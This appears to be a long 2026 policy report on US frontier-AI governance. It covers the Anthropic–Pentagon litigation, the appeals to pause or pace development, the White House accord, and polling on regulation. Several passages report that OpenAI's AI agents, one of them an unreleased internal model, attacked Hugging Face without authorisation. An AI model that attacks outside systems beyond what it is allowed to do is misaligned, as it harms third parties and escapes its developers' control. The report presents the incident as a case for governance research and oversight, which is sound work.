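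Securitisation theory fits the chip bills only partly. Legislators accepted the claim of a threat but chose a familiar tool, export licensing, and put it in a bill that Congress debates every year. The original House version of AI OVERWATCH would give Congress 30 days to block certain licences, which would limit the president's discretion instead of expanding it. The bills also impose almost no requirements on American AI developers. They make frontier AI safer only if those developers use a longer lead to be more careful.

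### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

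On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without its restrictions on surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He said he would label the company a supply chain risk if it refused, a designation usually associated with foreign adversaries. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that the law on surveillance had not caught up with AI. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any business with the company. The Defense Department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws.

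The Pentagon argued that elected officials and the law should decide how the armed forces operate. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called the demand "a simple, commonsense request" in a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *Dario Amodei, CEO and co-founder of Anthropic*. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) made the related argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier which reserves control over lawful military uses makes operations uncertain. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, and Amodei accepted that the department had the right to do so. The lawsuits were mainly about whether the government could go further and treat Anthropic as a danger.

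Two courts reached different results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. Officials had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and had continued to pursue a contract after calling the company a threat.

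On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), they did not doubt the company's good intentions but held that the law concerns what a supplier does, not why.

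The rulings are legally compatible because they apply different statutes, but the judges differed over how closely to examine a security claim. Lin asked whether officials had acted as if they believed in the threat, while the appeals majority asked whether the fear was reasonable and deferred more to the department. In April the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want to manage military purchasing "during an active military conflict" (quoted in Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). That refusal is the clearest example in the dispute of an audience accepting exceptional treatment on security grounds.

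The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but does not bar other agencies from using it. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

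Warnings about AI also helped the government's side. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026) reports that in November a Trump-aligned think tank supported the Pentagon by citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier models. If every frontier model is unpredictable, that is a reason to test them all but a poor reason to exclude one supplier. The Pentagon could fairly reply, however, that Anthropic trains each new version of Claude and that outsiders cannot easily check what the company has built into it.

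Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former security officials, including former CIA director Leon Panetta, sided with Anthropic and told the court that the company's position strengthens America's lead in AI.

### Three kinds of backlash

Sacks says AI companies exaggerate. In May 2025 he accepted that loss of control and mass unemployment were "legitimate things to worry about", but said there was no evidence for the level of alarm and suspected an agenda. By August 2026 he was calling the proposed testing body a "DMV for AI", comparing it to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. In an opinion article in The Blaze, *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, Wilcox (2026) adds that Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit if people came to distrust open-weight ones.

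Wilcox is right about that interest, and it is a good reason to want independent evidence. But the interest does not explain why people with no models to sell, such as Hinton, give similar warnings. The Pentagon dispute is also evidence against the idea that Anthropic's warnings are only marketing, since the company says its refusal cost it billions of dollars in business (although a reputation for principle has some commercial value). Sacks's objection to queues is more practical. A testing body with few staff and no deadlines could delay every release. A fixed deadline would reduce the delay, but the body might miss more problems.

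Other critics worry about what governments do with a security claim once people accept it. Davutoğlu argues in *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power* that when frontier AI becomes a strategic asset, decisions move towards executive officials and classified evaluations, which makes them harder for the public to see and contest. Wæver warned in 1993 that states might use security claims to expand their power without justification. Judge Lin's conclusion that officials had used national security to punish a critic gives this concern some support.

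The usual reply is that legislators can set limits in advance. The FRONTIER Act, for example, puts time limits on orders to halt a model, and Anthropic's draft bill gives a federal judge a role. These limits help, although the commerce secretary could renew the longer orders. Davutoğlu's critics could also point out that the executive branch can gain control over AI even without a safety law. The Pentagon was buying frontier models and setting its own terms for them when no such law existed.

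In *Frontier Panic*, the geographer Wakefield (2026) treats security claims about AI as a bid for authority. She compares AI safety to the climate politics of the 2010s. She argues that experts in both fields announce a catastrophic threshold and then claim the right to decide how close everyone else may come to it. She thinks guardrails will turn an open technology into a closed service run by a few companies, and will stifle the experiments that produce new art and ideas.

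She has a point about expertise, because developers run many of the tests on their own models. But someone can want authority and still be right about a danger. Her comparison mainly persuades readers who already think climate scientists exaggerated. Her essay also opens with an AI model's attack on another company, which is hard to group with catastrophes that have only been forecast. If the problem is that a few companies judge their own models, outside audits and published results would address it better than no controls would.

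### What the incidents of 2026 changed

Officials had two new kinds of evidence in 2026: the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and the unauthorised attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Politicians quickly began to talk about AI differently, but they risk little by doing so. They are more likely to have changed their minds if they give up an earlier position, or accept some loss, for reasons connected to the incidents.

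Obernolte and Trahan are the most promising example. They added a power to halt models between their June draft and the bill of 23 July. The attack on Hugging Face may have persuaded them, but they had also heard seven weeks of criticism of the draft and may have written the new power before the attack became public.

The administration seems to have changed its view of the technology more than its view of controls. Bullock observed that Mythos had changed the discussion among officials. By late August, according to Lin's order, the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in sensitive settings, while still defending its claim that the company was a security risk. Officials evidently took the model's abilities seriously, partly because they wanted to use them. Trump still preferred a voluntary accord with the companies to binding rules, and Sacks attacked pre-release testing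 after the July incident.

Congress has been more active, but its activity is weaker evidence of acceptance. In November, more than two dozen House members, led by two Democrats and a Republican, formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau and colleagues report that it plans to investigate quickly when AI systems malfunction and to advise Congress on the response. Joining doesn't commit members to vote a particular way, and the caucus formed just after an election in which more than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Some members may have been responding to the incidents and others to the voters.

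Democrats also plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Many of them sincerely want to know, but they would have a reason to hold hearings even if they didn't, because hearings would embarrass an administration that resisted binding rules. A vote on the FRONTIER Act would be better evidence of whether members accept the security claims, because members of both parties would have to say whether they would let an official stop an American company's model.

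## Calls to slow or stop frontier development

Most controls legislators have proposed let developers build ever more capable models, provided they test them, disclose the risks or accept an audit. Other people have asked developers to slow down or stop. Outsiders led the first well-known appeal, in 2023. By September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed that development had to slow. The White House responded with a one-page voluntary accord that does not limit the pace of development.

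### Four appeals

The earliest of the four was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs would not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that other AI research could continue and that existing products could stay on the market. The Decoder lists Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and three DeepMind researchers among the signatories. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, within the next six months, and MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023) noted that the pause had not happened.

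In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a much stricter demand, calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported its development. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI vastly more capable than humans and names Steve Bannon among the supporters. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted five Nobel laureates and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The institute later listed 71,390 signatures. The statement does not specify who should enforce the ban or how anyone would recognise a forbidden project before it succeeded.

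Employees of the developers made the next appeal on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In "Pacing the Frontier", they asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A copy of the list of signatories from the first day has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026). Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, gives a later total of 1,324.

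thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, credits the wording for much of this support. People could sign without agreeing that the time to slow down had come, and "pace" put off fewer of them than "pause" would have. Two OpenAI employees show how much room that left. Dean Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one, while Leo Gao wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". thezvi also reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the early signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn. About 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Those shares say little about what the other employees thought, since the list was a day old and many of them do not work on research.

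Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further than the July letter, which he had signed, and called for slower progress now. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to do much of the work of building its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and he thought that a more capable group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face attack could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

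1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law would otherwise get in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

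Anthropic committed itself only to the first.

| Appeal | Demand | Signatories | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Researchers and technology executives, mostly from outside the leading labs | Voluntary, with a government moratorium if that failed |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Ban superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | More than 70,000 people, including scientists, religious leaders and politicians | None specified |
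| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Build the means for a coordinated slowdown | More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers | None yet, since the tools do not exist |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Improve models more slowly, without halting | Amodei alone | Evaluators inside companies, then industry and international agreements |

The Future of Life Institute's demands became stricter over time, going from a six-month pause to a ban with no end date. The milder demands came from company insiders, who had not led the earlier appeals. They thought no company could stop alone, so they wanted a means of coordination before any decision to slow down. Amodei's essay combines the two approaches, but only one of its three steps, the evaluators, could begin without anyone else's agreement.

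### The case against slowing down, and the replies

The July signatories accepted the objection that slowing down alone gives the lead to a less careful rival. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) adds that everyone may still be safer if all slow down together. The strength of the objection to a coordinated slowdown depends on whether China would take part and on how much time American companies could spare if it did not.

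Researchers can estimate the American lead by comparing when each country's models reach the same test scores, although companies keep some of their best models private. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, while Axios reports that Chinese open-weight models are closing the gap. Only negotiation could show whether Beijing would agree to anything. Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps advanced chips from it. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The accusation is partly fair, and China has little reason to sign an agreement if it expects the terms to keep it in second place.

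Opponents also doubt that anyone could verify a slowdown. Large training runs are hard to hide completely because they need huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, but inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing. In his article on the July letter, thezvi mentions research from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggesting that a model's internal computations are exactly reproducible if the developer reports enough detail. An inspector could then rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results. Better research methods are much harder to detect, since a few engineers can keep them secret. Nobody yet knows how well verification would work, but governments could test an inspection scheme by having a developer conceal a practice project and seeing whether the inspectors found it.

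A slowdown would delay AI's benefits as well as its risks. This objection is personal for Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is right, even a short delay could lead to many deaths. He replies that progress would continue at a slower rate, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the risk of disaster. The Future of Life Institute argues in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that AI tools could help solve the most pressing problems without superintelligence. Medical researchers could eventually determine how much each kind of system contributes to new treatments, but how much risk to accept for an earlier cure is a moral question.

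The value of a delay also depends on what people do with it. Amodei thinks the 2023 pause "made little sense" because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria, and considers today's models far more instructive. Researchers could test this by measuring how often safety methods developed on one model still work on its successor. But he overlooks another use of the time. The July signatories complained that the world had no governance tools for a slowdown, and governments could have started building those in 2023 without waiting for better models.

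Another objection is that the power to slow AI development would itself be dangerous. Some critics of the July letter saw even preparing for a slowdown as a step towards "international tyranny", as thezvi reports. An agreement among the leading companies could also keep newcomers out. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, acknowledged that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust problems, since competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back. Open-weight models are a check on the largest companies, but an effective agreement would probably have to restrict them because outsiders can keep improving them during a slowdown. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* points out that the same labs had championed openness only days earlier.

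Supporters of a slowdown can answer that a race to develop AI also concentrates power. If AI can build its own successors, the first company to develop such a system may get far ahead of everyone else. Legislators could limit the risk that a slowdown concentrates power by restricting only the largest developers and letting courts review the restrictions. People's views on which danger is worse depend mostly on how much they trust governments and companies, and experiments are unlikely to settle the disagreement.

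Company leaders may also gain from the warnings. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his essay. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the company, in its leaked prospectus, described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have strong legal reasons to list every serious risk in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence of either sincerity or marketing. A slowdown could protect Anthropic and OpenAI from competitors who are catching up, but could also delay the models they need to justify their valuations. Nearly a quarter of the July letter's first signatories were anonymous, so they gained no publicity from it, though some of them may own shares.

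Motives are hard to establish, but outsiders can check whether companies keep their promises. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. According to thezvi, the labs have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. That concern is understandable, but the labs could have foreseen it in September.

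### Who changed position in 2026

OpenAI changed its position the most. In July the company said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had been a leading advocate of acceleration, but he told reporters that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording of the employees' letter. In September he promised to admit evaluators and wrote that he agreed with Amodei "that we need to pace the frontier", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He called the attack on Hugging Face the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI's commercial plans changed less. Basu reports that on the day of the White House accord it launched products meant to act more independently, and that it was seeking at least $30 billion from investors.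 But Altman said it would delay its own share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions".

In June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not want to use one now. In November he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", although he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement. He wants any federal law to leave states mostly free to go further.

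Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's proposal, according to Alberto. DeepMind's chief strategy officer and its head of AI safety had signed the July letter, as had Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, welcomed the White House accord on the grounds that its controls should give people more confidence that AI will work as intended. His reason concerned testing rather than the speed of development.

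Musk had signed the 2023 letter, but his company, xAI, was absent from the July one. He answered Amodei's essay with "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that this did not commit him to any policy. He later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding models would do little about the danger that worried Amodei most, since one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was an internal research system that OpenAI had never released.

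Investors have the most to lose from a slowdown. Axios estimates that about 40 per cent of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and that a record one-third of the country's wealth depends on those shares. OpenAI's fundraising and Anthropic's planned share offering both rely on investors continuing to pay for rapid growth.

Some campaigners thought the insiders' appeals were too weak. Nate Soares of MIRI called the July letter "softpedaling". He said that experts disagree about whether AI has a small or an overwhelming chance of destroying civilisation, and that officials would close a bridge at once if its engineers were that divided. He wanted the letter to ask for the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. thezvi agreed with Soares's wording but thought many people would not have signed a letter that said "stop". He also pressed Amodei to say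 whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. That condition would remove Amodei's objection about authoritarian states, leaving him to argue from the benefits of AI and his confidence that companies can build it safely.

### The government's response

Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan* describes the Trump administration's 2025 strategy as ensuring that government does not slow AI innovation. President Trump later rejected Amodei's proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and on 29 September 2026 he promised not to "stifle" the technology.

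Trump's officials had nevertheless delayed individual models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes two months of restrictions that summer, with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6. The administration was therefore willing to hold back particular products at its own discretion, but not to commit to a general slowdown.

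The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also of 29 September, has four parts, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and stop them from hacking other systems, have an internal team check those controls, work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent committee of its board responsible for getting problems fixed. The companies will also meet to agree on standards. The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

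Trump signed the accord alongside the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the agreement provides for no common auditor or agreed testing method, so a company can choose a lenient auditor. The accord also relies heavily on internal teams. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

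The accord partly matches Amodei's first step, but it does not require an outside auditor to be permanently embedded. Its meetings on standards could begin his second step, but the companies made no promise about the rate of progress. Amodei called the accord "a start". David Sacks, who had dismissed calls for pre-release testing in August, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump.

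On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage. Campaigners had spent a year trying to ban superintelligence. The government's new term is almost the same word, but it covers ordinary chatbots.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and keep America in the lead. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that the force will consult companies, public interest groups and religious organisations, and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (around the start of February 2027). Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026) identifies Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its head.

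The accord gained deadlines on 3 December, when officials met the signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for controlling their models by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance. The companies may therefore hire auditors up to a month before setting the standards those auditors might be expected to apply. Still, the dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word. They also fall well before 2028, when Illinois law will begin to require independent audits.

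The government did less about international coordination, the July letter's only request. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Amodei applauded the channel in his November essay. The channel helps after an incident, but a joint slowdown would need limits agreed in advance and a way to check them. The dialogue could eventually produce those, but the announcement did not commit either country to slowing down.

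### Why the result was voluntary

Trump signed the accord less than three weeks after Amodei's essay. Its terms were modest, perhaps because the appeals contained few demands that a government could quickly turn into rules. The July signatories wanted preparations, and the part of Amodei's plan that was easiest to adopt was a measure Anthropic and OpenAI had already accepted. If so, the White House asked the industry to do roughly what the industry had already offered. But Amodei had also asked governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, and the accord does not require them.

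Trump's own opposition is a simpler explanation. Congress would need two-thirds majorities to pass a binding law over his veto, while an accord needed only signatures. This fits the timing and Sacks's satisfaction with the result. It may also explain why Amodei signed something weaker than he wanted, since refusing would not have produced a law. It does less to explain why an administration that had held back individual models would not write down rules for doing so, unless officials preferred to keep their discretion.

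The companies may also have preferred a voluntary agreement. The Western Journal, a conservative outlet, described the accord as an attempt to avoid "the heavy hand of regulation", and public promises could reduce the pressure on Congress to act. However, OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules earlier that month, and Amodei wrote in November that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as "a complete solution". Companies can still endorse regulation in general while resisting each bill. Because so much American wealth was invested in AI, both the companies and the president had a reason to avoid anything that might frighten investors.

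The accord may also be a first stage, since it refers to later laws. Amodei argued in September that companies should set standards voluntarily while legislation was under way, because passing laws takes time.

These explanations are compatible, and the events of 2026 do not show how much each contributed. How the companies respond to a specific bill would be better evidence. If they support a bill with penalties and limits on the speed of development, and Trump blocks it, his opposition will look decisive. If they lobby to weaken such a bill, it will be much harder to dismiss the suspicion that they wanted a voluntary agreement all along.

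## What the public wants, and how much it matters to voters

About two-thirds of Americans tell pollsters they want more regulation of AI, but the White House accord was voluntary. Politicians can safely ignore a majority like that if its members disagree about the details or vote on other issues. Support for controls, differences between the parties' voters, and the issue's effect on votes are therefore best considered separately.

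### Support for controls

When pollsters offer a simple choice, large majorities of Americans put safety ahead of innovation. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters from May 2026, in which 80 per cent said regulations protecting the public interest should come first and 19 per cent chose those promoting innovation. A Democratic and a Republican firm ran the poll together, which makes a partisan slant in the wording less likely. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, found 76 per cent for safety and 12 per cent for innovation.

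Questions about the amount of regulation get somewhat smaller majorities. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center commissioned a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65 per cent of them said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, and 8 per cent said "too much". Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put support for more regulation at 66 per cent in October, up six points since December. Navigator is a polling project that advises progressive campaigners, but its figure is almost the same as Annenberg's.

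Polls deserve more caution when their sponsors have a stake in the answer. The AI Policy Institute, the pro-regulation group that also polled on SB 1047, surveyed 3,969 likely voters in eight states in February 2026 and ran a companion poll in ten congressional districts. The title of its report, *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), is as much a message to candidates as a finding. The sample is large and the institute discloses its methods, but its results are most convincing where pollsters without a position on AI find the same thing.

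Lundgren and Tallberg tested the preference for safety in a more demanding way. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each respondent saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in three respects:

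- their purpose, which was either to protect people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen innovation;
- their authors, who were either governments or technology firms;
- their reach, which was either national or international.

Because the features varied at random, the researchers could measure how much each one affected people's choices. A safety purpose made respondents about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal. They chose proposals with a safety purpose roughly 56 per cent of the time, and those without one 44 per cent of the time. This effect was about four times that of government authorship or international reach. The 12-point figure understates the preference because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43 per cent of pairs. Where the purposes differed, the safety proposal must have won roughly 60 per cent of the time.

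A 60–40 preference is clear, but much narrower than Fox's 80–19. Some of the difference comes from the other countries and from careless answers. About 39 per cent of respondents failed a check that told them which two answers to tick, though the preference was only slightly stronger among those who passed. Respondents also had to weigh safety against other things they cared about, as they would with a real bill.

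The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and weaker still in India. In China the result pointed the same way but could have been due to chance. The Indian result is also uncertain, because the paper's main text treats it as statistically significant while the supplement reports that it falls just short of significance. The Indian sample included few people with little education, and the researchers gave some of them 17 times the weight of an average respondent, so a few answers could shift the result. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India put more value on growth driven by technology.

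Preferences on the other features varied more between countries. Respondents in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred governments to write the rules, while Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms. Respondents in five countries favoured international rules, but Chinese respondents wanted national ones and Americans had no clear preference.

The experiment did not cover frontier models. A respondent who wants protection from faulty police software may have no view on whether an official should be able to halt a training run. The results are therefore evidence that respondents see safety as a general priority, but little evidence of their views on any of the controls proposed in Congress.

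### Support for a pause

A pause in AI development gets less support than regulation in general. In mid-September 2026 Public First polled more than 2,000 people for Politico in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. According to a summary by Irtafax, between 45 and 51 per cent, depending on the country, thought AI was already advanced enough and further development should be paused. Between 31 and 40 per cent wanted work on more powerful models to continue.

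The poll began the day after Amodei published his call for slower progress, so respondents may have been more anxious than usual. Between 55 and 65 per cent of respondents also saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. These answers measure fear and aren't evidence of how likely that outcome is.

Many more people think AI is moving too fast than want to stop it. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports an October Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may want only better testing.

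Campaigners still cite polls from 2023. That April, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation close to effective altruism, estimated that 51 per cent of American adults would support a pause on some AI research and 25 per cent would oppose one. YouGov had just found 58 to 61 per cent support. Rethink Priorities thought the difference might be due to its more neutral wording, which described the signatories of the pause letter as "some" technology leaders and mentioned that others disagreed. But one of YouGov's three versions also included an opposing argument and still found 60 per cent support, so wording may not fully explain the difference. Both polls predate nearly all the models that people now argue about.

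### What the answers are worth

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out, which survey researchers call agreement bias. It inflates support for regulation when people are asked whether they agree that AI "requires regulation", as they were in one part of Lundgren and Tallberg's survey. Chinese respondents agreed most strongly, averaging 5.6 on a seven-point scale, yet they showed no reliable preference for safety when they had to choose. They also rated every kind of proposal higher than people elsewhere, which the researchers attribute mostly to habits in using rating scales. Forced choices avoid agreement bias, so the Fox result is better evidence than a similar majority on an agree-or-disagree question would be.

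Many respondents also know little about the subject and form an opinion while answering. In the seven-country experiment, people picked the first proposal in a pair 56 per cent of the time, whatever it contained. The random design keeps this from skewing the results, but the order would have less effect on people with firm views.

How a poll describes AI can affect the answers even more. Rethink Priorities found that 48 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, while a Monmouth University poll two months earlier had found 9 per cent. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves". It also offered fewer answer options, so the description may account for only part of the gap. Rethink Priorities warned that questions on such an unfamiliar topic might produce "pseudo-opinions". That is less likely in 2026, when 78 per cent of Annenberg's respondents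 had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, but people who have heard about AI may still not know what an audit of a frontier model involves.

Most of the polls also leave out the drawbacks of safety controls. Respondents can say that safety comes first without considering that a real control might delay a medicine, raise the price of a service or lower the value of a pension. Annenberg's respondents would notice some of these losses, because 57 per cent of them expected AI to help medical research. Even an accurate description of the drawbacks that the California Chamber of Commerce listed in its SB 1047 poll would probably have reduced support.

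The drawback of safety controls that pollsters ask about most often is losing ground to China. In Stagwell's *September Harvard Caps / Harris Poll* (2026), two-thirds of voters put the safe use of AI above competition with China. In the Associated Press poll, about eight in ten adults called it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Trump's voters are less willing to accept losing ground. Nearly half of those in Public First's poll said the United States should not fall behind other countries, even if keeping its lead meant taking risks.

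Researchers could easily test how much people would give up for safety. They could repeat the seven-country experiment with an added drawback, such as a two-year delay in new treatments or a monthly charge, and see how large it has to be before people stop choosing the safer proposal. Until someone does this, majority support for safety shows what people prefer but very little about what they would sacrifice for it.

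### Where the parties' voters differ

Most voters in both parties usually give the same answer on regulation, but the gap between the parties varies widely by question. The trend over time is clearest in Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), which covers concern about AI in daily life since 2021.

| Poll, 2026 | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
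|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, May (Balara) | Protecting the public should come before innovation | 80% | 83% | 77% |
| *Trump and AI*, September | Safety is the higher priority | 76% | 80% | 73% |
| Pew Research Center, June | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 52% | 56% | 49% |
| Navigator Research, October | More regulation | 66% | 74% | 61% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 77% | 53% |
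| Associated Press-NORC, October (Boston 25 News) | AI is developing too fast | 64% | About 75% | About 50% |

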